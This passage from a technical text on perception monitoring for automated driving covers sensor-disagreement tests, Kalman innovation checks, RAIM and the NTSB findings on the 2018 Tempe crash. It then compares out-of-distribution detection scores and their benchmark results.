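The fused estimate is (40.0/0.09 + 43.0/1.00) / (1/0.09 + 1/1.00), or about 40.25 m. Its standard deviation is 1/√(1/0.09 + 1/1.00), or 0.29 m, slightly below the lidar's 0.30 m. Nothing about this estimate looks unusual. The formula for its standard deviation does not include the two readings, so the result would still be 0.29 m if the camera had given 80 m.

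The disagreement shows only in a separate calculation, which divides the squared difference by the variance to expect in it:

T = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = 3.0² / (0.09 + 1.00) = 8.26

If both sensors work and their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, T follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. T then exceeds 6.63 in 1% of cases, so a value of 8.26 triggers an alarm at that limit.

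The test's sensitivity is limited mainly by the less precise sensor, so it can miss large errors in the more precise one, which has the most influence on the fused estimate. The test raises an alarm only when the two distances differ by at least 2.7 m. If the lidar develops a constant error of 2 m, nearly seven of its own standard deviations, the test raises an alarm in only about a quarter of frames. That error shifts the fused distance by 1.8 m, because the lidar has 92% of the weight. The same error in the camera would be equally hard to detect but would shift the estimate by only 0.17 m.

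A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for a car. At ten comparisons a second, it would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds for each object. Reducing the rate to 0.001% raises the limit to 19.5, so the sensors must differ by 4.6 m to trigger an alarm. Accumulating small differences over many frames, as CUSUM does, can detect a lasting error sooner.

The test needs a number from each sensor for the same object. If the camera's detector misses the van, the test can't compute a difference, and the monitor needs a rule for whether a missing detection counts as disagreement.

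### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A monitor can use a prediction in place of the other sensor. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, predicts the next measurement from its previous estimate and a model of motion, then corrects the estimate with the actual measurement. The difference ν between the measured and predicted values is the innovation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives its covariance as

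S = CΣCᵀ + R

where Σ is the uncertainty of the predicted state, C converts the state into the quantity that the sensor measures, and R is the sensor's noise. The innovation test then computes

d = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance with the prediction in place of the mean. Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 40.0 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the lidar reads 41.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. S is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and d is 1.5²/0.25 = 9, again above 6.63.

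*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) adds rules for practical use. For example, the monitor labels a robot "suspect" only after several alarms in a row and "faulty" only after more of them, and it declares no new faults while the filter's uncertainty is too large.

The chi-square limit is valid only if the filter's assumptions hold. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) gives an example in which a half-second delay and an imperfect motion model produce innovations with a nonzero average, even though the sensor has no fault. Conversely, a slow drift in the sensor can shift the filter's prediction in the same direction, so each innovation stays small.

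Many filters also discard any measurement that fails the test. If the car ahead brakes harder than the model allows for, the filter may reject correct readings and keep its wrong prediction. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that discarding readings also distorts later checks. For a single measurement, d should average 1. If the filter rejects everything above 3.84, which removes 5% of normal readings, the accepted values average about 0.76. An engineer could then wrongly conclude that the filter overstates its uncertainty.

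### Finding the faulty sensor

When two sensors disagree, the difference alone does not show which one is wrong, but a prediction can help. As an optional extension, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes comparing each sensor's output with a prediction made from earlier frames and suspecting the sensor that differs more from it.

A third sensor allows a vote. Suppose a radar with a standard deviation of 0.5 m measures the distance to the parked van as 40.1 m. Its difference from the lidar scores 0.03, and its difference from the camera scores 2.9²/1.25 = 6.73, just above the limit. The radar and lidar agree with each other but not with the camera, so the camera is probably wrong. If the radar had measured 40.3 m, however, its difference from the camera would have scored 5.83, below the limit, and the vote would have been unclear.

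Some systems treat a fault in one sensor as more serious than a fault in another. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes an emergency stop if its Kistler sensor has a critical residual. Otherwise it stops only when satellite positioning and lidar both have critical residuals. A fault in just satellite positioning or just lidar puts the car into a degraded mode.

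Satellite navigation has used the same logic for decades in receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver has to find its three coordinates and its clock error. Four satellites provide just enough measurements for these four unknowns, so if one signal is false, the equations normally still have an exact solution, but it gives the wrong position. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can check for a false signal. It finds the position that best fits all five signals, adds up the squared normalised residuals, and compares the sum with a chi-square limit.

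With five satellites, the receiver cannot identify which signal is false, because leaving out any one leaves four, and any four signals fit a position exactly. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and test the remaining five, and only the set without the faulty satellite should pass.

| Quantity | Needed for an estimate | Needed to detect one fault | Needed to identify one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
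| Distance to an object | 1 sensor | 2 | 3 |
| Position from satellites | 4 satellites | 5 | 6 |

These numbers are minimums, and they are enough only if the fault is large compared with the noise and the satellites are well spread across the sky. Engineers need 2f + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity to identify f simultaneous faults, because with fewer, the faulty sensors could match or outnumber the good ones.

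Aviation also requires a bound on the errors that the test could miss. The receiver uses the satellites' positions and the expected noise to calculate a protection level, the largest position error that could plausibly escape detection. If the protection level exceeds the limit for the current phase of flight, such as 556 m horizontally for some approaches, the pilot is not allowed to rely on the position, even if every satellite is working.

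In a similar calculation for the lidar and camera, the smallest constant lidar error that the 1% test detects 99% of the time is 5.1 m. That error shifts the fused distance by 4.7 m, which the fused standard deviation of 0.29 m does not reflect. Such a bound also requires a trustworthy model of the errors, which engineers have for satellite signals but rarely for the outputs of a neural network.

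### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo with radar, lidar and cameras, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) under automated control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

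| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
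| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sound and a plan to slow gradually |

The system reported no sensor failure, and technicians had calibrated the sensors five days earlier. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the ultrasonic sensors and near-range cameras were not in use, but their range was only 5 m, which the car covered in a quarter of a second.

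The system detected the pedestrian in time but failed to predict her path. Whenever its classification of her changed, it ignored her earlier positions when making a new prediction. It therefore treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the lane like a vehicle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

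A residual test between radar and lidar might not have raised an alarm, because both detected an object and NTSB does not list separate positions that would show a disagreement. Comparing classes would have flagged a mismatch between "vehicle" and "other" 5.2 seconds before impact. A monitor that counted class changes would have recorded at least three by 2.6 seconds before impact.

An innovation test could have reacted earlier if the system had kept the pedestrian's track each time it reclassified her. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, the system predicted that she would stay still. At a normal walking pace, she would have moved about 1.4 m in that second. If each lidar position had a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the shift would score 1.4²/(0.09 + 0.09) = 10.9, above the test's 1% limit.

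Such an alarm would have left enough time to stop. Within the system's braking limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s. It was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, but only about 22 m away at 1.2 seconds, when the system detected the emergency. These estimates benefit from hindsight, though, and one crash cannot show how often the same monitor would raise an alarm for harmless objects whose classification keeps changing.

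An alarm would also have needed a response. Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the system was designed only to slow gradually and alert the operator. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact.

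The NTSB named the operator being distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. It also stopped suppressing braking and left Volvo's automatic braking active. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

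### When sensors fail together

The argument for adding sensors usually depends on their failing independently. If each of two sensors misses a hazard 1% of the time and the misses are independent, both miss it 0.01% of the time. Common-cause failures, in which a single event affects several sensors at once, make this calculation invalid. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, both miss the hazard about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. Adding a third sensor with the same shared cause would lower this rate only to 0.10%.

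Fog, a failed power supply, a wrong clock or mud across the front of the car can each affect several sensors at once. In satellite navigation, someone can broadcast a complete set of false signals that passes RAIM because the signals all agree on the same wrong position.

Cao and colleagues measured how often camera and lidar detectors miss the same objects. They ran a separate detector for each sensor on nuScenes and checked 187,544 labelled objects. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, the camera detector alone found 8.6%, the lidar detector alone found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The next table compares the rate of joint misses with the rate expected if the two detectors missed objects independently.

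| Distance | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 31.2% | 21.3% |

At every distance, both sensors miss the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent, so distance does not fully explain the joint misses. Objects hidden behind others are hard for both sensors to detect. Shared training data may also contribute, because two networks trained on the same labelled scenes can both do badly on whatever those scenes rarely contain. The study does not separate these causes. It also counts an object as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough, so some "missed" objects were probably detected in slightly the wrong place.

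Based on these results, a monitor that compares the two lists would report a mismatch for 31% of objects in ordinary driving and raise no alarm for another 31% that both detectors missed. Even within 10 m, 24% of objects would cause a mismatch. A usable monitor would have to focus on objects in the car's path and on mismatches that persist. It would also have to handle cases where one detector reports an object that doesn't exist, which Cao and colleagues did not count.

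### Learned fusion without one of its sensors

A network that fuses features learns from examples how much to use each sensor. If both sensors work in every training example, it has no reason to learn how to manage with one. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, removed each sensor in turn on nuScenes and measured mAP for three designs:

| Available sensors | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
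|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 66.9% | 64.2% | 67.4% |
| Lidar only | 56.4% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| Camera only | 1.1% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detects almost nothing, even though the camera images are intact. Those images contain plenty of usable information, since the camera-only detector in the study by Cao and colleagues reaches 55.0% on the same collection. In a car that uses BEVFusion, the camera therefore provides almost no backup if the lidar fails.

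Training can reduce this dependence. SB-BEVFusion learned from a mixture of examples with both sensors, only lidar and only cameras. *MambaFusion* (2026), which also removed sensors at random during training, keeps 85.2% of its normal mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. Because mAP is an average over all objects, it does not show whether the lost detections were distant parked cars or pedestrians directly ahead, so it cannot establish the paper's claim that the remaining performance preserves essential safety margins.

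Bad data from a sensor can harm detection more than no data. Essl and colleagues also report the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mAP with the accuracy of position, size, speed and other properties. SB-BEVFusion scores 69.6% with lidar alone but only 35.7% with both sensors under the heaviest "camera fog". If the fog affected only the camera images, as the label suggests, ignoring the camera would have nearly doubled the score. But the system would have needed a monitor to detect that the camera's data was bad. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion methods can hide a sensor's degradation without identifying the faulty sensor.

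Cao and colleagues partly address this with a map that estimates how reliable each sensor is at each place around the car. Using the map raises BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5% to 69.6%, and engineers can inspect it before release. However, its inputs are distance, direction and the density of lidar points, so a fogged lens would not lower the camera's estimated reliability.

Other repairs act on the fused features of an existing detector. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, report gains of 1.2% when cameras drop out and 4.4% in low light. These gains are modest, and the researchers chose the types of fault in advance. *SARFusion* (2026) argues that many robust fusion methods focus on predefined corruptions or the failure of a whole sensor, although distance, occlusion and local faults can affect individual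 objects within a single frame.

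## Out-of-distribution input: definition and detection scores

Two sensors can agree and both be wrong if neither sensor's network has learned to recognise the object in front of the car. A monitor can catch some of these cases by checking for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. All other inputs are in-distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits a 2016 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel with the name "out-of-distribution detection".

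### What counts as out-of-distribution

The distribution is the whole process that produced the training data, including the choice of cities, seasons, cameras and classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) treats detection as a statistical test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x came from the training distribution P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution Q.

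Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on where it comes from, while whether it is an anomaly depends on how far it departs from a record. An input can also be outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the developers declared in advance. Suppose a car's ODD is European roads in daylight, and its training images come from Germany by day and by night. In the table, the training images serve as the record for anomalies.

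| Input | Anomaly | OOD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man on stilts, like one in a single training image | yes | no | no |
| An ordinary German street at night | no | no | yes |
| A delivery robot of a type that came onto the market after training | yes | yes | no |
| A Chinese road sign in China | yes | yes | yes |

The definition is hard to apply when the two distributions overlap. A photograph of an empty road in a new city comes from a different process, but it may look exactly like the training images, in which case no test on that photograph alone could show the difference. In practice, researchers call an input OOD if the training process would almost never have produced anything like it. Nobody can calculate that probability for a camera image, because the developers have only a sample of the process's output.

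### Changed appearance and new kinds of things

A covariate shift changes how known classes look, as when fog sets in or the manufacturer installs a new camera, but leaves the correct labels the same. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training.

A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume might appear in none of the training images. The correct label is still "pedestrian", so any shift is a covariate shift. Whether an image of this pedestrian is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on how the developers collected their data. If they drove through a city for a year, they could have recorded such a pedestrian but happened not to, so the image is rare but in-distribution. If they photographed only actors in ordinary clothes, the same image is OOD.

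A road may appear in the training images only with the sun between 20 and 60 degrees above the horizon. At 19 degrees it looks almost the same, but at 2 degrees it has long shadows and strong glare. This is again a covariate shift, and it is inside an ODD of "daylight". The definition does not specify the angle at which the road becomes OOD, so in practice the detector's threshold sets it.

Many researchers use a narrower definition that avoids both problems. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as finding inputs outside the training categories. Under that definition, the dinosaur and the low sun are both in-distribution, and a good network should handle them. An engineer who wants an alarm in glare therefore cannot rely on a detector tested only on new classes.

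Researchers also grade semantic shifts by their distance from the training classes. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble those classes, and far-OOD inputs do not. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives dogs and wolves as an example of a near pair. For a network whose classes are pedestrian, cyclist and traffic sign, someone on an electric scooter is near-OOD and a refrigerator lying in the road is far-OOD.

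The appropriate response to an out-of-distribution input depends on the kind of shift. Engineers might filter the noise out of a degraded image, discard a corrupted one and retrain the network on a new class. A detector's score rarely helps them choose among these responses. Jaziri and colleagues tested several detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones well, but the scores for butterflies, handwritten digits and altered CIFAR-10 images overlapped heavily with one another. Jaziri and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, different input distributions can produce the same distribution of scores. Their own method computes many numbers for each image instead of one.

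### What each score reads and needs

Common detection scores use quantities other than the input's probability density, although density would be an obvious choice. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that densities estimated by deep generative models are unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution input.

| Score | What it reads | What it needs besides the classifier |
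|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Softmax outputs | Nothing |
| Energy | Logits | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Class means and a covariance matrix from labelled training images |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features | Stored features of the training images |
| ViM | Features and logits | The main directions of the training features, and a scaling constant |
| Reconstruction error | Usually the input | A network trained to rebuild normal inputs; no classifier |
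| Ensemble disagreement | Outputs of several networks | Several separately trained networks |
| Vision-language scores | The image and a list of names | A network trained on images with captions, which replaces the classifier |

### Scores from the network's output

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. The monitor takes the largest class probability and raises an alarm if it is too low. This number is misleading if taken at face value. In the paper's experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score can still be useful because detection only requires that unfamiliar inputs usually score lower than familiar ones. Researchers still use it as the baseline for new methods.

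Softmax discards part of the information in the logits. Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score to keep it:

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A higher energy is more suspicious. The table compares the two scores for three sets of logits.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| 4, −4, −5 | 0.9995 | −4.0 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 0.50 | −6.7 |

Each logit in the second row is 6 lower than in the first. This divides every exponential by exp(6), or about 403, so each class keeps the same share of the total. The softmax probabilities therefore do not change, but the energy rises by 6. If familiar images typically produce a top logit near 10, this higher energy suggests that the network found little evidence for any class in the second row.

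Liu and colleagues report that a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a top probability of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also show that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

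The third row shows the opposite weakness. The evidence for two classes is equally strong, so the network's choice between them is arbitrary. The top probability of 0.50 would trigger most alarms, but an energy alarm set at −6 would not go off.

Training also does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, because the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability, stays the same when a constant is added to every logit. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of familiar images overall, because it raises the correct class's logit, which dominates the sum that determines the energy. They also offer a version that further trains the network to assign higher energies to a separate collection of unfamiliar images.

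Current methods often adjust the features before computing an energy score. For example, ReAct caps extreme feature values, which could otherwise raise the logits of an unfamiliar image. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 detectors, including ReAct and its relatives DICE, ASH and SCALE.

### Distances between features

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a network's features. The method runs the training images through the network and computes the mean features of each class. It then computes one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, from the images' deviations from their class means. A new image's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. With 1,024 features, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, few enough to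 estimate from a million images, unlike the two trillion needed for raw pixels.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such features would give class probabilities of the same form as softmax. However, a network with a softmax output need not have features distributed this way. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that both assumptions fail in several widely used networks. In particular, the length of the feature vector varied far more between images than it would if the features were normally distributed.

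In those networks, images with longer feature vectors received higher scores, whether or not the images were familiar. A plain black image often produces a short feature vector, so it could pass as normal. Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing any means or distances. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), with lengths 5 and 10, both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction counts. Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the mean of all training images, which reduces the influence of variations common to every class. Rozumnyi and colleagues use the two variants both separately and combined.

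*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption about the shape of the distribution. Its detector also divides each feature vector by its length, then measures the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A larger k protects against oddities in the training data. Suppose the three nearest training images are at distances of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.62, and the closest is an odd image that a labeller should have removed. With k = 1 the score is 0.05 and the new image looks familiar, but with k = 3 the score is 0.62.

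The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances can disagree when a class has several clusters. If the training images show trucks only from the front or the side, their features may form two clusters, with the mean for "truck" in the empty space between them. An unfamiliar object whose features fall there is close to the class mean but far from every training image, so the nearest-neighbour score would flag it and the Mahalanobis score would not.

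The drawback is memory use. A million images with 1,000 features each, at four bytes per number, take up 4 GB. However, Sun and colleagues point out that approximate methods can search very large collections in milliseconds.

### ViM: combining features and logits

A classifier usually has more features than classes, so some changes in the features do not affect the logits. If a logit is the sum of two features, the pairs (3, 1) and (103, −99) both give 4, although the second may be unlike anything in the training data. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Scores based on feature distance detect such changes but do not measure how strongly the logits favour a class.

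Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the two sources. Their method finds the directions that account for most of the size of the training features and removes that part from the new image's feature vector. The length r of what remains is small for typical images. ViM multiplies it by a constant α to make an extra logit, which stands for "none of these classes", and includes it in the softmax:

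ViM = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The constant α is the average top logit on the training images divided by their average remainder. If these averages are 10 and 2, α is 5. An image with logits (10, 2, 1) and a remainder of 2 then scores 0.50. Raising the remainder to 3 with the same logits increases the score to 0.993. Keeping the remainder at 2 but lowering the logits to (4, −4, −5) gives 0.998. A larger remainder or lower logits can therefore raise the score. Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks images exactly as the sum αr + E would, so it is in effect the energy score with a correction from the features. ViM remains in use, and the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues includes it as one of two detectors that combine features with logits.

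### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on normal inputs can serve as a detector, with the squared difference between an input and its rebuilt version as the score. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that the network will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly.

Reconstruction error can miss OOD inputs because autoencoders often rebuild them accurately. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) cites reports of this for several types of OOD inputs, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) links the problem to highly expressive networks. A network that has learned to rebuild edges and smooth surfaces can also rebuild them in objects absent from its training data. A stronger bottleneck makes this harder, but it also worsens reconstruction of normal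 images.

*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) introduced an early fix, which added a distance computed on the autoencoder's compressed representation of the input. Newer detectors often use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to the input, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) report that diffusion models can also reconstruct OOD inputs as well as normal ones, or better. Their detector therefore adds a second signal, the sensitivity of the model's internal features.

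### Disagreement within an ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed estimating uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a group of networks with the same design and task. The networks start from different random settings and receive the training data in a different order. They tend to agree where the data constrain them and may differ elsewhere, so the spread of their outputs can serve as an out-of-distribution score.

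Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 that an object is a pedestrian. The average is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.34. If they give 0.70, 0.68 and 0.67, the average is again 0.68 but the standard deviation is only 0.01. The standard deviation therefore distinguishes disagreement between the networks from a case where all three are similarly uncertain, which the average alone cannot do.

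Disagreement between networks is an indirect sign of unfamiliarity, because the method never compares the input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that networks that have converged on similar solutions agree closely even when their prediction is wrong. Five networks also need five times the training, storage and computation of one. Substitutes that use fewer resources include Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their settings. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared these substitutes with full ensembles on image classification and found that full ensembles were best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

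### Comparing an image with names

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Its developers trained the two together on captioned images, so that an image and a fitting description receive similar features. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's features with those of each class name. Users can therefore change the list of classes by supplying new names, without retraining the model.

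This changes what OOD means. Such a model is trained on a very broad collection of images, which may well include dogs. If so, a dog is OOD only because "dog" is missing from the user's list of names.

The MCM score applies softmax to the similarities between the image and the known names and takes the largest result. Suppose a picture of a dog has similarities of 0.25 to "pedestrian", 0.22 to "cyclist" and 0.20 to "traffic sign". Rozumnyi and colleagues divide each similarity by 0.01 before the softmax, which gives a score of 0.95, so the dog is mistaken for a pedestrian with high confidence.

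NegLabel adds names of things outside the list and computes the share of the total that falls on the known names:

s = (sum over known names) / (sum over known names + sum over added names)

Each term in the sums is exp(similarity/0.01). The value of s depends heavily on whether someone supplied a suitable name. If "dog" is among the added names, with a similarity of 0.28, s falls to 0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the nearest added name is "cat", with a similarity of 0.24, s is 0.74.

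NegLabel takes its names from a dictionary and keeps those least similar to the known classes. This probably makes it weaker for near-OOD inputs, since it is unlikely to choose "wolf" when "dog" is a known class. EOE instead asks a language model for plausible unknown classes. Xu and colleagues show a multimodal language model a typical image of each known class and ask for names of things that could be confused with it. For far-OOD inputs, the suggestions stayed too close to these images, so the researchers instead prompted the model with artificial images of unrelated things. All these methods still depend on anticipating what unknown inputs might contain.

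### Setting a threshold from normal data

Developers rarely have a representative sample of the OOD inputs a system will meet, so they usually set the threshold from normal data alone. Suppose they compute the energies of 1,000 normal images and sort them from lowest to highest. If the 950th is −6.2, a threshold of −6.2 accepts 95% of these images. In the example above, the image at −10 would pass and the one at −4 would trigger an alarm. Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Müller and Hein all follow this rule.

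Like conformal p-values, this rule controls only the false-alarm rate, here at about 5%. If unfamiliar images mostly have energies around −8, nearly all of them will pass as normal, and the normal data alone would not show this.

Developers should set the threshold using normal images that they did not use in training. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, sets its thresholds at a percentile of the reconstruction errors on the training data. A network usually reconstructs its own training data better than new data of the same kind, so a threshold set this way can cause more false alarms than intended. The mistake is easy to see with nearest-neighbour distances, because a training image is at distance zero from its own stored copy.

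An overall rate can also hide large differences between conditions. Suppose a tenth of the normal images show night scenes, and 40% of those exceed the threshold. If the overall rate is 5%, only 1.1% of daytime images exceed the threshold. The monitor would seem well adjusted on average but be unusable at night. Separate thresholds for day and night would correct this, provided there are enough images of each.

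Some detectors need OOD examples to tune other settings, even if the threshold comes from normal data. ODIN, for example, rescales the logits and slightly alters the input. Lee and colleagues criticise it because its developers tuned those adjustments on OOD samples. A detector tuned on images of fog may work for fog but not for snow.

### From whole images to object detectors

Most of these scores come from research on classifiers for whole images. A car needs an object detector, which proposes many boxes in each image, computes class scores for each box, and deletes the boxes with low scores. A score for the whole image is of little use here, because a dog that takes up 1% of a picture of an ordinary street may hardly change the image's features.

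The monitor can instead score each box, but only the boxes that the object detector keeps. Suppose the detector deletes every box whose top class score is below 0.5. A monitor using the maximum softmax probability would easily flag an unfamiliar object with a score of 0.3, but the detector has already deleted its box. The monitor receives only the unfamiliar objects that the network labelled with confidence, which are the hardest to recognise as unfamiliar.

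Object detectors learn to treat everything without a label as background. If dogs appear in some of the training images but "dog" is not a class, training penalises boxes around them. The network may then learn to ignore dogs, and no score computed on its boxes would reveal the omission.

Keeping the low-scoring boxes creates another problem, because most of them contain only road or sky. Many object detectors compute a separate probability for each class, so an empty patch of road can have logits of −5, −6 and −7. Its energy is then 4.6, which is far more suspicious than the −4 in the earlier example, even though the patch contains no object. The energy score does not distinguish an unfamiliar object from no object, because both can make all the logits low.

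False alarms also increase with the number of boxes. If each frame has 20 boxes and each box has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of frames will contain at least one false alarm.

To catch objects the detector missed, a monitor needs information that does not depend on the detector's bounding boxes. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a monitor can compute a score for every part of the image, including places where the object detector found nothing. Lidar can show that something solid is in the road without identifying it. A tracker can flag an object that was in the last frame and has disappeared without moving out of view. Each of these methods has limitations, and camera and lidar detectors often miss the same objects.

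The test also has to count the unfamiliar objects that the object detector misses. Suppose a test drive passes 100 unfamiliar objects, the detector draws boxes around 40 of them, and the monitor flags 36 of those boxes. The monitor has caught 90% of the unfamiliar objects that were boxed, but only 36% of all those the car passed.

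## What benchmark results show about these scores

An out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark consists of a trained classifier, a set of normal test images, and other collections of images that represent unfamiliar inputs. The detector scores every image, and researchers compute AUROC and FPR@95 for each OOD collection. Here, FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that the detector misses.

### Near and far test sets

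OpenOOD, a widely used suite of benchmarks, specifies which image collections serve as unknown inputs. Its main benchmark uses ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Networks train on its 1.28 million training images, and its 50,000 validation images serve as normal inputs. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images, and NINCO, with 5,878 images that people checked individually for ImageNet classes. The far-OOD sets are 10,000 plant photographs from iNaturalist, 5,640 pictures of textures, and OpenImage-O, with 17,632 mixed photographs.

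A smaller benchmark uses CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Its near sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and its far sets contain images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, ran common detectors on 11 public ImageNet networks. The table gives averages over the networks.

| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR@95 | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR@95 |
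|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.2% | 73.2% | 85.2% | 53.6% |
| Energy | 71.8% | 73.4% | 78.5% | 56.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.1% | 76.9% | 89.7% | 44.4% |
| ViM | 76.9% | 72.7% | 91.2% | 38.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 64.0% | 92.3% | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 82.0% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 29.5% |

Nearest-neighbour distance and ViM had an advantage here, because Lee and Kang chose their settings on the test sets themselves. VarRatio is Lee and Kang's own score, and it has no setting to choose. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distances from an image's features to every class mean:

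VarRatio = ln(smallest distance) − ln(variance of the distances)

A familiar image is usually close to one class and far from most others. With distances of 1, 9 and 11, the variance is 18.7 and the score is −2.9. With distances of 6, 7 and 8, no class is close, the variance is 0.67, and the score rises to 2.2. When it rejects 5% of normal images, even this score misses 60% of near-OOD images and 29% of far-OOD images.

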